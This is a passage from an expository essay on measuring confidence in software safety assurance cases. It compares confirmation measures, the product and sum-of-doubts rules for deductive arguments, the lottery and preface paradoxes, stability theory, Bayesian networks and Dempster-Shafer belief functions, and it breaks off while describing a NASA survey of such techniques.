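| Neutral to confident (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Confident to very confident (0.9 to 0.99) | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The last row matters most in safety work, because there the evidence cuts the doubt from 10 percent to 1 percent. This step has one of the two highest scores on Good's measure but scores almost zero on Keynes's. No probability can exceed 1, so a claim that is already likely cannot become many times likelier. Even a proof scores only 0.30 on Keynes's measure if the claim starts at 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby call a score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm" and suggest trying another measure, but 0.26 is close to the highest score the claim could have received.

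These measures can rank the same pieces of evidence in different orders, so they are not just different units for a single quantity, as feet and meters are for length. They measure different things: how many percentage points the claim's probability rose, how many times likelier the claim became, and how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. "Stronger evidence" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses among them.

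Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the measures can disagree, but argue that assurance requires strong support, and that the measures are likely to agree when support is strong. They also see value in using several measures, since each makes assessors think about the evidence differently.

This reply is reasonable if the question is whether to accept one piece of evidence, but it is less convincing for comparisons. Suppose one report raises a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.999, and another raises a claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.95. Most people would call both reports strong. The first scores higher on Good's measure (3.0 to 2.2), but the second scores higher on Keynes's measure (0.98 to 0.30) and on the difference (0.85 to 0.50). A manager therefore still has no agreed way to tell which report was stronger evidence.

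A fixed threshold would also rule out some conclusive evidence. If assessors demanded 0.5 on Keynes's measure, they would have to reject even a proof of any claim whose prior probability was above about 0.32. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend a rigid numerical criterion, and expect people to think about prior beliefs and counterclaims informally and try out numbers to sharpen their judgement.

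### Support for a claim and for its consequences

Evidence can support a claim without supporting something that the claim entails. For example, someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and tells us that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4, which scores 1.1 on Keynes's measure. If the card is the ace of hearts, it is red. But half of the aces are red, as are half of all the cards, so the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2 and every measure gives zero.

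Evidence that supports a claim can even count against something the claim implies. If we learn that a card drawn from a standard deck is either a spade or the ace of hearts, 14 cards remain possible. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/14, while the probability that it is red falls from 1/2 to 1/14. Measuring support by posterior probability avoids this problem, because "red" can never be less probable than "ace of hearts".

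An assurance case passes claims upward by deduction, so developers could easily make this mistake. Suppose they claim, in one sentence, that the software contains no unreachable code and always responds in time. A good coverage report supports the sentence because it supports the first half. The sentence entails the second half, but the report is no evidence that the software responds in time. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for every part of a compound claim. They also apply confirmation measures to the useful claim. If the measurement is "the card is an ace" and the useful claim is "the card is red", the score is zero, which shows that the measurement doesn't support the useful claim.

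Philosophers call the padded sentence the problem of irrelevant conjunction, and they use it to test the measures. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) look for a measure on which evidence supports a claim more than it supports the same claim with something irrelevant added. Suppose the report raises the probability of "no unreachable code" from 0.5 to 0.9, while an independent timing claim stays at 0.5. The probability of the combined claim rises from 0.25 to 0.45. With the padding, Good's measure drops from 0.95 to 0.39 and the difference from 0.4 to 0.2, but Keynes's measure stays at 0.26. Fitelson had earlier found strong grounds for preferring the likelihood ratio, which is Good's measure without the logarithm.

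Good's measure has trouble with another kind of conjunction. Suppose assessors accept a claim if it scores at least 1, and the evidence raises each of two independent claims from 0.5 to 0.9. Both claims score 0.95 and fail. The claim that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.81, scores 1.11 and passes. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that rules this out:

1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C).

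Shogenji's measure gives 0.85 to each claim and to the pair. *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji's measure* shows that it ranks cases in the same order as the most general measure that meets this requirement on thresholds. Anyone who insists on the requirement must therefore accept Shogenji's order. For the four steps in the table above, from top to bottom, Shogenji's measure gives scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, so it ranks them in the reverse of Keynes's order.

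Others choose a measure based on what they want to do with the number. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, asks for an interval scale, on which equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in support, and concludes that only Good's log-likelihood measure is a suitable candidate. Statisticians have a similar dispute. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) favors the ratio of posterior to prior, which is Keynes's measure without the logarithm, because it makes statistical inference much simpler to develop.

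Good's measure seems best for assurance because it penalizes padding, registers progress when confidence is already high, and makes assessors consider that the claim may be false. But this depends on what assessors need, and someone who cared more about consistent thresholds could reasonably choose Shogenji's.

### Surprising and diverse evidence

In the second form of Keynes's measure, the score is high when the evidence is likely if the claim is true but unlikely in general. Evidence that everyone expected anyway can hardly change anyone's mind. The same reasoning applies to a second piece of evidence, E2, when the assessor already has a first, E1. The rules of probability give:

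P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1).

The left side is the factor by which E2 increases the probability of the claim. The right side is large when E2 would surprise someone who knew only E1, but not someone who also knew that the claim was true.

Suppose testing has left an assessor 80 percent sure that a program contains no unreachable code. More tests of the same kind would succeed 99 percent of the time if the program has no such code, but also 95 percent of the time if it does, because they tend to miss whatever the earlier tests missed. The assessor therefore expects success with a probability of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.982. Success multiplies the assessor's confidence by 0.99 / 0.982, raising it to just under 81 percent.

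Static analysis might also give a clean report 99 percent of the time if the program is clean, but only 20 percent of the time if it is not. The assessor then puts the probability of a clean report at 0.832, and receiving one raises confidence to 95 percent. The whole advantage comes from the gap between 95 percent and 20 percent, which depends on how far the blind spots of the two methods overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby are pleased to see the familiar advice to seek diverse evidence "put on a rigorous footing". The formula supports the advice, but engineers still have to estimate the overlap, usually with little data.

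### How much evidence there is

Keynes also wrote about the "weight" of an argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence, whether favorable or not. This is different from the measure that bears his name. If a good test result and a worrying review cancel out, the assessor's confidence returns to where it began and every confirmation measure is zero for the two together. The weight has still increased, because the assessor has more relevant evidence. The terms are easy to confuse because people also call Good's measure the "weight of evidence".

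Keynes's illustration uses two urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and the other with black and white balls in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the argument about the first urn has more weight. After drawing ten white balls in a row, replacing each one, a person who knew the contents of the first urn would still put the probability of white on the next draw at 1/2, while a person drawing from the second urn would have good reason to expect white again.

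Weight is closer to indefeasibility than any of the confirmation measures, because it bears on how easily new information could change the assessor's mind. It also distinguishes the team that searched for defeaters for a year from the team that searched for a week, even if both end up equally confident. But Keynes offered no general scale for weight. Two bodies of evidence can be compared only in some cases, such as when one includes everything in the other and more. Keynes also saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, and was unsure whether the idea of weight had much practical use.

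Weight may not increase with every relevant discovery, although Keynes assumed that it does. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* cites Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence sometimes reveals that our evidence was less complete than we thought. For example, an assessor might learn that the program has an operating mode nobody tested. This fact is relevant evidence, but it also shows how incomplete the earlier evidence was.

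## What happens when a deductive argument is given probabilities

After weighing the evidence, assessors have a probability for each premise of the argument but not for the top claim. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks more generally what we should think of a conclusion when we can see that the argument is valid and think its premises are true without being sure. The obvious proposal is to keep the deductive structure, attach a probability to each premise, and calculate the probability of each conclusion in turn, up to the top claim.

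### Two rules for carrying confidence upward

Consider a step with one subclaim, S, and one side-claim, W. Because the step is deductive, the parent claim is true whenever S and W are both true. It must therefore be at least as probable as the two together:

P(parent) ≥ P(W and S) = P(W) × P(S | W).

Here P(S | W) is the probability of S given that W is true. If the two premises are independent, the truth of W does not change the probability of S, so the assessor can multiply the two confidences. With 0.95 for each, the result is 0.9025. This is the product rule, and it extends to any number of independent premises.

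The second rule starts from the ways in which the premises can fail. At least one of them is false with probability

P(not W) + P(not S) − P(both are false).

Leaving out the last term can only make the total larger, so the doubt about the parent claim cannot exceed the doubt about W plus the doubt about S. With 5 percent for each, the doubt is at most 10 percent and confidence is at least 0.90. This is the sum-of-doubts rule, and it holds however the premises are related. In 1966 Patrick Suppes proved the general result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic and Probability*, 2013). The philosopher Ernest Adams later built a logic of probability around it.

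Independence is a strong assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of programs that share a computer. To show that the programs cannot interfere with each other, developers might argue separately that each keeps to its own time slots and that each keeps to its own memory. The same operating system may enforce both limits, so one flaw in it could make both claims false.

Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless thought the product rule was defensible. Every claim in a sound argument has to be true, so whoever assessed S did so in a context where W was true, and their number was really P(S | W). This works only if W was not also assessed on the assumption that S was true. Suppose W and S are either both true or both false, and each has a probability of 0.5. An assessor who judges each on the assumption that the other is true will give both a probability of 1. The product is then 1, although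 the chance that both are true is only 0.5. To avoid this error, the assessor has to judge the premises in order, assuming only the earlier ones each time. Rushby had recommended the same ordering in 2020 for a different reason, to keep the argument from becoming circular.

### A hundred premises

Suppose a top claim rests on a hundred premises and the assessor is 99 percent sure of each. The product rule gives a confidence in the top claim of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero, because a hundred doubts of 1 percent add up to 100 percent.

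Bloomfield and Rushby reach similar figures by building an argument in layers. Each claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and the assessor is 99 percent sure of everything in the bottom layer.

| Layers of argument | Premises at the bottom | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.08 | 0 |

(They round at each layer, so their last two products are 0.52 and 0.07.) The rules give similar results when the total doubt is small, but the results differ more as it grows. An argument with 256 premises is not unusually large for a real system.

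When an assessor is 99 percent sure of each of a hundred premises, the chance that all are true depends on how their failures are related. If all the premises rely on one laboratory's honesty and nothing else could make them false, they are true or false together, and the chance is 99 percent. If they are independent, it is 37 percent. If exactly one premise must be false and each is equally likely to be the one, it is zero. The individual figures therefore establish only that the chance is between zero and 99 percent.

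The last situation shows that the product is a guaranteed minimum only if the premises are independent or the assessor has judged them in order. The sum of doubts needs neither condition. It is also the best guarantee available without further information, because if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some distribution of the probabilities makes the conclusion as doubtful as the rule allows. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, derive a practical limit from this: if each premise carries a 1 percent doubt, nothing can be guaranteed about a conclusion that needs a hundred of them. A guarantee then requires fewer premises or an argument that does not depend on every one.

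### Why a minimum is not an estimate

Both rules concern the chance that all the premises are true. The top claim may be true even if one of them is false, so its full probability is

P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(top claim | some premise false).

With a hundred independent premises at 99 percent, the first term is 0.37. Suppose the top claim would still be true nine times out of ten when at least one premise is false. The second term is then 0.63 × 0.9, or 0.57, and the top claim has a probability of about 0.94. An assessor who reported 0.37 as their confidence in the system would greatly understate it.

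The safety argument gives reasons why the top claim is true if the premises are true. Those reasons imply nothing about the top claim if a premise is false, so the figure of nine in ten does not come from the argument. The marking rules described earlier reflect the same limitation, since a false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported rather than false.

The missing term may be large for engineered systems. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how modern aircraft can be so safe when these rules yield so little confidence in them. Part of their answer is that the rules don't account for the kind of system the argument is about. A flight-control computer reads its sensors many times a second, so a small fault usually spoils only one or two cycles before the next few correct it. Aircraft also carry duplicate components that outvote a faulty one. A premise about the software can therefore be false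 without anything dangerous happening.

In papers from 2022 and 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby nonetheless treated confidence in the parent claim as roughly equal to confidence in the premises together. They acknowledged that the results were conservative and said the absolute values meant little. They proposed using the figures to compare arguments for the same system, or parts of one argument, because they held that the causes of the low values apply uniformly. This is doubtful, because a detailed case has more premises than a brief one and so loses more confidence under both rules, even if the detail makes it more convincing.

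### Shape and deletion

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves found that the rules have two consequences that make such comparisons harder. The first is that the shape of the argument has no effect on confidence in the top claim, even though people write structured arguments to set out the reasoning between the evidence and that claim. If the premises at the bottom keep the same probabilities, developers can rearrange everything above them without changing the result. Each claim's confidence is the product of the confidences below it, and multiplication gives the same result in any order and any grouping. Addition does too, so the sum of doubts behaves in the same way.

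This conflicts with the aviation guidelines, which accept one long step between the code and the high-level requirements at Level D but require two shorter steps at higher levels. The two shorter steps are supposed to give more confidence, but they need extra evidence, which adds factors below 1 to the product. The score therefore falls unless the assessor becomes more confident of the rest.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people will be more confident of the evidence for two short steps. They also let the assessor multiply the result at any step by a factor f for the strength of that step's justification. An assessor who distrusts the long step might set f at 0.8. But if the assessor is certain that the premises entail the parent claim, the parent claim cannot be less probable than the premises together. An f below 1 is therefore coherent only if the assessor has some doubt that the step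 is deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to state such doubts as side-claims.

The second consequence is stranger. Deleting a branch of the argument, along with its evidence, raises confidence in the top claim. Removing a factor below 1 from a product makes the product larger, and removing a doubt from a sum makes the sum smaller. The unreachable-code example shows the effect, with invented probabilities:

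| Premise | Full argument | Static analysis deleted | Static analysis deleted and side-claim revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unreachable code of the kinds testing can expose | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The team measured coverage on the machine code | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| No unreachable code of the kinds static analysis can expose | 0.95 | – | – |
| The methods used expose every kind | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
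| **Product** | **0.80** | **0.84** | **0.56** |
| **Sum of doubts** | **0.78** | **0.83** | **0.53** |

In the middle column, confidence rises even though the team has discarded half its evidence. The last column follows Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 answer to this problem. Unless the deleted branch was redundant, the step above it is no longer deductive, and the developers have to repair it. In this example, the side-claim was that testing and static analysis together expose every kind of unreachable code. It must now be that testing alone does so, which is much harder to believe, and confidence drops to 0.56.

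This answer is correct, and it shows that the middle column does not describe a legitimate argument. But the drop comes entirely from the new figure of 0.60, which a person had to supply. Until somebody notices that the side-claim has changed its meaning, the rule gives a higher figure after the deletion. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to the paper saying that they no longer recommended either rule for general use, because they had developed others that account for why a claim has several subclaims. In their later report, they still consider the old rules right for some steps.

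### Premises that the argument can spare

The 2024 reply makes an exception for redundant branches, and Adams's work helps with these. Suppose a reactor's cooling system will work if its sensor works and at least one of its two pumps works. The safety case has a premise that each of these three parts works, and a fourth premise, not needed for the claim, that a control-room display works. The doubts are 1 percent for the sensor, 2 percent for each pump and 4 percent for the display, for a total of 9 percent.

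Adams and Levine's refinement weights each premise by how essential it is to the argument. The argument fails without the sensor premise, which gets a weight of 1. It still holds if one pump premise is removed but not if both are, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The display premise gets a weight of 0. The doubt about the conclusion is then at most the sum of the weighted doubts about the premises, 1 + 1 + 1, or 3 percent. Deleting the display premise no longer changes this bound.

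The second pump does not lower this limit, however. If the developers delete it from the case, the first pump becomes indispensable and the limit is 1 + 2, which is again 3 percent. The limit has to hold however the failures are related, even if both pumps always fail together. If all the failures are independent, the doubt with two pumps is only about 1.04 percent. Nearly all the value of the second pump therefore depends on the claim that it fails separately from the first, and that claim needs its own evidence.

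Adams and Levine give an example in which redundancy helps even in the worst case. Interviewers telephone 1,000 people, and 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, since that relies on every answer, but "at least 600 are Democrats" is much safer. Suppose each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The doubts about all 1,000 answers add up to 10, where 1 is certainty, so the rule guarantees nothing about the exact figure. "At least 600" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. Each answer therefore has a weight of 1/30, and the doubt is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or 21 percent. If the errors are independent, the doubt is less than one in a billion.

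The gap between 21 percent and one in a billion shows how much of our confidence comes from assuming independence. Adams and Levine regard that assumption as inductive. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when its logic is valid but its premises make the conclusion credible only if their errors are independent. A safety case with hundreds of premises may well be of this kind. Its steps can all be deductive while confidence in it depends on an assumption that is not stated anywhere in the argument.

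### The lottery and the preface

Assurance 2.0 accepts a premise once the evidence for it crosses a threshold, and from then on treats it as settled. Philosophers have long argued about a similar principle, that it is rational to believe a statement if its probability exceeds some threshold. Richard Foley named it the "Lockean thesis". In general, the principle is not compatible with deduction. If the threshold is 0.95, someone who gives each of two independent statements a probability of 0.96 should believe both, but the probability that both are true is only 0.92, which is below the threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) investigates which thresholds make the principle compatible with deduction.

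Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows how this gap can lead to a contradiction. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, ticket 1 has a 99 percent chance of losing, so by the Lockean thesis we should believe it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If we may combine our beliefs by deduction, we should believe that all the tickets will lose, but we also know that one will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because a bigger lottery produces the same contradiction.

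Kyburg resolved the lottery paradox by denying that we must believe the conjunction of everything we believe. We can accept that any one ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. Safety engineers cannot do the same, because a top claim that rests on a hundred premises requires them all to be true together.

David Makinson's preface paradox, published in 1965, is closer to their situation. A careful author believes every statement in a new book, but also knows that all their previous books contained mistakes, and so writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements in the book and the admission in the preface cannot all be true. Unlike the beliefs that each lottery ticket will lose, the statements in the book could all be true, though this is unlikely. With 300 independent statements, each 99 percent likely to be true, we would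 expect three mistakes, and the chance of none is about 5 percent.

An assessor who has accepted every premise of a large safety case is in the author's position. They can have good grounds for accepting each one and still think it likely that at least one is false. But if they judge the case sound, they are committed to every premise being true. So an assessor could declare an argument with a hundred premises sound while being only 37 percent confident that it is.

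Rushby could answer that an indefeasible premise has survived a search for objections, which is more than passing a probability threshold. This is true, but the difficulty remains unless the search leaves no doubt at all. A better remedy is to make the threshold depend on the size of the argument. To guarantee 90 percent confidence in a top claim with a hundred premises, the doubts must add up to no more than 10 percent, so the assessor needs to be 99.9 percent sure of each premise. Adams's results imply that some such threshold always exists for an argument of a given size, but tests and reviews may not be able to justify 99.9 percent confidence.

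### Could indefeasibility be a number?

Rushby defines indefeasibility by whether new information would change the decision, not by how probable the claim is. Philosophers have described probabilities that withstand new information. Rushby's account cites none of this work, but comparing the two shows what a numerical version of his standard would involve.

Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if new information would move it little. To measure resilience, we list the statements we might learn, find the one that would move the probability furthest, and subtract that movement from 1. Keynes's two urns show how resilience differs from the probability itself. The chance of drawing white is 1/2 for both. For the urn with known contents, the results of ten draws with replacement would not change that chance, so its resilience is 1. For the other urn, if we start by treating every proportion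 of white balls as equally likely, ten white balls in a row would raise the chance of another to 11/12. The probability would move by 0.42, so its resilience is 0.58.

Resilience alone does not make a claim believable, since the first urn's probability is perfectly resilient at 1/2. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief requires the probability to be high as well. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the exact definition. A statement X is stable for a threshold t if

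P(X | E) > t

for every piece of information E that is consistent with X and has a probability above zero. Leitgeb's stability rule then tells a person to find the most specific stable statement, and to believe it and whatever follows from it. Since all the person's beliefs follow from a single statement, they never contradict one another, and any conclusion that the person deduces from them is also a belief. (Leitgeb later allowed people to choose a less specific stable statement.)

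To test whether X is stable, we look for the evidence that would lower its probability most without ruling it out. That evidence leaves only the least probable way for X to be true and all the ways for it to be false. With a threshold of 1/2, X is therefore stable if each way for it to be true is more probable than all the ways for it to be false put together.

Suppose a team is about to run a static-analysis tool on a program, and an assessor distinguishes four possibilities:

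| Program | Tool's report | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No unreachable code | No error | 0.93 |
| No unreachable code | Error (a false alarm) | 0.02 |
| Some unreachable code | Error | 0.04 |
| Some unreachable code | No error | 0.01 |

The claim "no unreachable code" has a probability of 0.95, but it isn't stable, because the probability that it is true and the tool raises a false alarm is 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 probability that it is false. If the tool did report an error, the probability of the claim would fall to 0.02 / 0.06, or one third. The first row on its own is stable, because 0.93 is more than 0.07. The assessor should therefore believe that the program has no unreachable code and that the tool will report no error. The belief about the program follows from a stable statement, even though the assessor would have to drop it if the tool reported an error.

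Now suppose nobody has thought of the tool. The assessor distinguishes only two possibilities: the program has unreachable code, with probability 0.05, or it has none, with probability 0.95. The claim is stable, because no information that the assessor can express in these terms could lower its probability without ruling the claim out. The program and the assessor's confidence in it are the same as before, and the claim has become stable only because the assessor has left out a source of evidence against it.

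The sensible course is to run the tool. If it reports no error, confidence rises to 0.93 / 0.94, or about 99 percent, and an error report from that run can no longer undermine the claim. This is a good model of a search for defeaters, in which the team looks for information that could change its mind so that the information cannot turn up later.

The lottery shows the same dependence on how we divide the possibilities. If we count each of the 100 tickets as a separate possible winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because its probability would drop from 0.99 to 0.5 if we learned that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The only stable statement is that some ticket will win, so we should not believe that any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox disappears. But if we distinguish only between "ticket 1 will win" and "ticket 1 will lose", then "ticket 1 will lose" is stable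 and we should believe it.

The same problem arises outside lotteries. If any claim has a 1 percent chance of being false and someone distinguishes 99 or more ways for it to be true, at least one of those ways must have a probability of 1 percent or less, and the claim is no longer stable. A safety claim for a complicated machine can be true in far more than 99 ways.

Stability also puts an abrupt limit on how many premises an assessor can believe together. Suppose the premises are independent, the assessor is 99 percent sure of each, and the possibilities are all the combinations of true and false premises. With 68 premises, the chance that all are true is 50.5 percent, and the assessor should believe all of them. With 69, the chance is just under 50 percent, so the assessor can no longer believe them all. Since nothing distinguishes one premise from another, the assessor should then believe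 none. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects stability partly because it places implausible constraints on what people can believe at a given time, and this limit seems to be an example.

Stability is too strict as a version of indefeasibility because it requires a claim to withstand any information consistent with it, however contrived, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby ask only about credible information. It is also too lenient, because it covers only the possibilities that somebody has listed, and the objections that worry a safety assessor most are the ones missing from the list. An assessor could add an entry for "something we have not thought of", but would then have to give it a probability, which again depends on how often a diligent search misses something.

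## Bayesian networks, belief functions and the counterexamples to them

A Bayesian network lets the assessor enter figures for the chance that a claim is true despite a false premise and for the dependence between premises, both of which the product and sum-of-doubts rules handle poorly. Belief functions distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence about it, which a single probability does not. Researchers have based many methods for assessing safety cases on these two theories. These methods generally involve calculating confidence without first checking whether the argument is sound.

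### Filling in the missing term

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each statement. An arrow from "the specification is correct" to "the program is correct" means that the program's chance of being correct depends directly on whether the specification is correct. The assessor fills in the tables, and software then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of any statement, given whatever the assessor supposes about the others.

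In 2012 Hobbs and Lloyd proposed writing whole assurance arguments as Bayesian networks. Part of their example, which Graydon and Holloway recalculated, concerns a product's safety manual. Application developers have the information they need if the manual defines the constraints on development, the scope of the product and the system's safe state. The chance that they have what they need is 40 percent if only the constraints are missing, 60 percent if only the scope is missing, and 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, if both are missing. Engineers call this pattern a "noisy AND".

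Suppose the assessor is certain about the safe state and 80 percent sure of each of the other two. The probability that the developers have their information is then

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.81.

The product rule would give only 0.64. The difference is the chance that the developers manage with an incomplete manual. That chance depends on the 40 and 60 percent figures, which somebody had to supply.

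The noisy AND also saves the assessor work. For a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no statements, a full table of combinations has 1,024 rows, but a noisy AND needs little more than one figure for each statement. It assumes that each statement that doesn't hold weakens the claim independently of the others.

### The testing network

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to examine how much a successful round of tests reveals about a program. They adapted it from a 2007 paper in which Littlewood and Wright studied how much confidence a second kind of evidence adds to an argument. The argument they modeled combines testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Graydon and Holloway point out that Littlewood and Wright did not propose their network as a general technique for assessing safety cases.

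In the testing network, programmers write the program from the specification and testers use the same specification to make the test oracle, so if the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle are both likely to be wrong. The network also includes the specification's testability, which is how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it is correct.

| Statement | Assumed probability |
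|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The program is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| The specification is highly testable | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
| The oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 99% if testability is high, 70% if low |
| The oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | 2% if testability is high, 1% if low |
| A correct program passes | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
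| An incorrect program passes | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

Programmers may depart from a correct specification, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, or write an incorrect program because the specification is wrong, with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Only 1 percent of specifications are wrong, but they account for about a third of incorrect programs, and those programs are nearly always tested with a bad oracle. As a result, the oracle is bad for 35 percent of incorrect programs but only 3 percent of correct ones, so the tests are less reliable when there are errors to find.

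Bloomfield and Rushby then require high testability before anyone runs the tests. Most of the wrong specifications fail this check, and the share of incorrect programs that meet a bad oracle drops from 35 to 10 percent. They report these results:

| | Testability unknown | High testability required |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
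| The program is correct, given that it passed | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The program is correct, given that it failed | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Without the testability requirement, a pass is only about three times as likely from a correct program as from an incorrect one, compared with more than seven times as likely with it. Confidence after a pass is high mostly because it was already 98.5 percent before the tests. For the same reason, a program that fails the tests when there is no testability requirement is still more likely to be correct than not.

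However, the printed inputs do not produce all these results. With a 30 percent chance that an incorrect program passes under a bad oracle, the figures in the first row would be 13.7 and 7.6 percent. That chance would have to be about 86 percent to give 33.07 and 13.33. Software that rescales 30 and 5 to add up to 100 would turn the 30 into about 86, so somebody may have entered the table incorrectly. At 86 percent, an incorrect program would pass under a bad oracle more often than a correct program does. That could happen if the oracle and the program share a misunderstanding, but it is a different assumption from the one in the table.

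Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their inputs were "plucked from the air". They care more about the relationships than the values, and the main relationship, that requiring testability helps, holds with either figure. But the discrepancy in one table entry more than doubles the chance that an incorrect program passes. A regulator who needed the probability itself would have to know where every entry came from.

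The network's main advantage is that whoever builds it has to think about what depends on what. In the corresponding safety argument, "the specification is correct" and "the oracle is correct" are separate subclaims, and the diagram doesn't show that one error could make both false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that a useful network can't be derived automatically from an argument, because a person has to add the missing dependencies. Denney, Pai and Habli's 2011 technique copies the structure of the argument into a network, so it adds the complexity of the mathematics but loses much of the benefit.

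### Disbelief and ignorance

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without dividing its support among them. Suppose a blurred camera image shows a traffic light. An assessor might put 0.5 of the support on red, 0.2 on yellow, 0.2 on "red or yellow" and the remaining 0.1 on "any color". Belief in a statement is the total support for everything that entails it, so belief in red is 0.5 and belief in "red or yellow" is 0.9. The plausibility of a statement is one minus the belief in its denial. The only support against red is the 0.2 on yellow, so the plausibility of red is 0.8.

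A claim in a safety case has just two possibilities, true and false, so three numbers are enough:

- belief, the support for the claim's being true;
- disbelief, the support for its being false;
- uncertainty, the support that the evidence does not commit either way.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Audun Jøsang drew them as the corners of a triangle in which every point is a possible opinion about a claim. An opinion in the uncertainty corner means that the assessor has no evidence.

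Ayoub and colleagues, in one of the techniques that Graydon and Holloway studied, assess a claim that a hazard will occur with a probability below one in a million. A fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard, gets belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. Test results get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To combine the two by Dempster's rule, we multiply every part of one opinion by every part of the other:

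| | Tests: belief 0.5 | Tests: disbelief 0.2 | Tests: uncertainty 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault tree: belief 0.7** | 0.35 (true) | 0.14 (conflict) | 0.21 (true) |
| **Fault tree: disbelief 0.1** | 0.05 (conflict) | 0.02 (false) | 0.03 (false) |
| **Fault tree: uncertainty 0.2** | 0.10 (true) | 0.04 (false) | 0.06 (uncertain) |

The cells for "true" add up to 0.66, those for "false" add up to 0.09, and the uncertain cell is 0.06. The two conflict cells, where one source supports the claim and the other opposes it, add up to 0.19. Dempster's rule discards these and divides the other values by their sum, 0.81. The combined opinion has belief 0.815, disbelief 0.111 and uncertainty 0.074.

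Jøsang's own rule for combining sources gives a different answer. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explains opinions as counts of observations. With its usual settings, an opinion with belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2 corresponds to 7 observations in favor of the claim, 1 against it and 2 units of initial ignorance. The test results correspond to about 3.3 in favor and 1.3 against. Jøsang's rule adds up the observations but counts the 2 units of ignorance only once, which gives belief 0.70, disbelief 0.16 and uncertainty 0.14. Belief therefore stays at about 0.70, whereas the other rule raises it to 0.815 on the same evidence. Engineers who use belief functions have to choose a rule, and the numbers assigned to the evidence don't determine which one.

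Both rules also assume that the sources are independent. If an assessor combines the fault tree analysis with a second copy of itself, Dempster's rule raises belief from 0.70 to 0.90. A more likely mistake is to treat two reports as independent when they rest on the same data or the same engineer's assumptions.

The benefit of the extra number is clearest when two claims would get the same probability. Suppose nobody has investigated one claim, while another has a strong proof in its favor and a failed test against it. An assessor might reasonably give each a probability of 0.5. As opinions, though, the uninvestigated claim has uncertainty 1, while the disputed one might have belief 0.49, disbelief 0.49 and uncertainty 0.03 (rounded). The team needs to collect evidence about the first claim, but it already has plenty about the second and needs to find out which piece is wrong. Keynes made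 a similar point with his two urns, and belief functions let the assessor record the difference.

The separation is useful when people report evidence, but less useful for judging the reasoning that connects the claims, where most of the problems in the NASA study arose.

### How the NASA study worked

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for published techniques through web and database searches, automatic alerts, references in other papers and the work of selected researchers. They found twelve, described in fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or its close relatives, and one takes weighted averages. They did not search systematically and did not think they had to, because they would not draw conclusions from the proportion of papers on each side.

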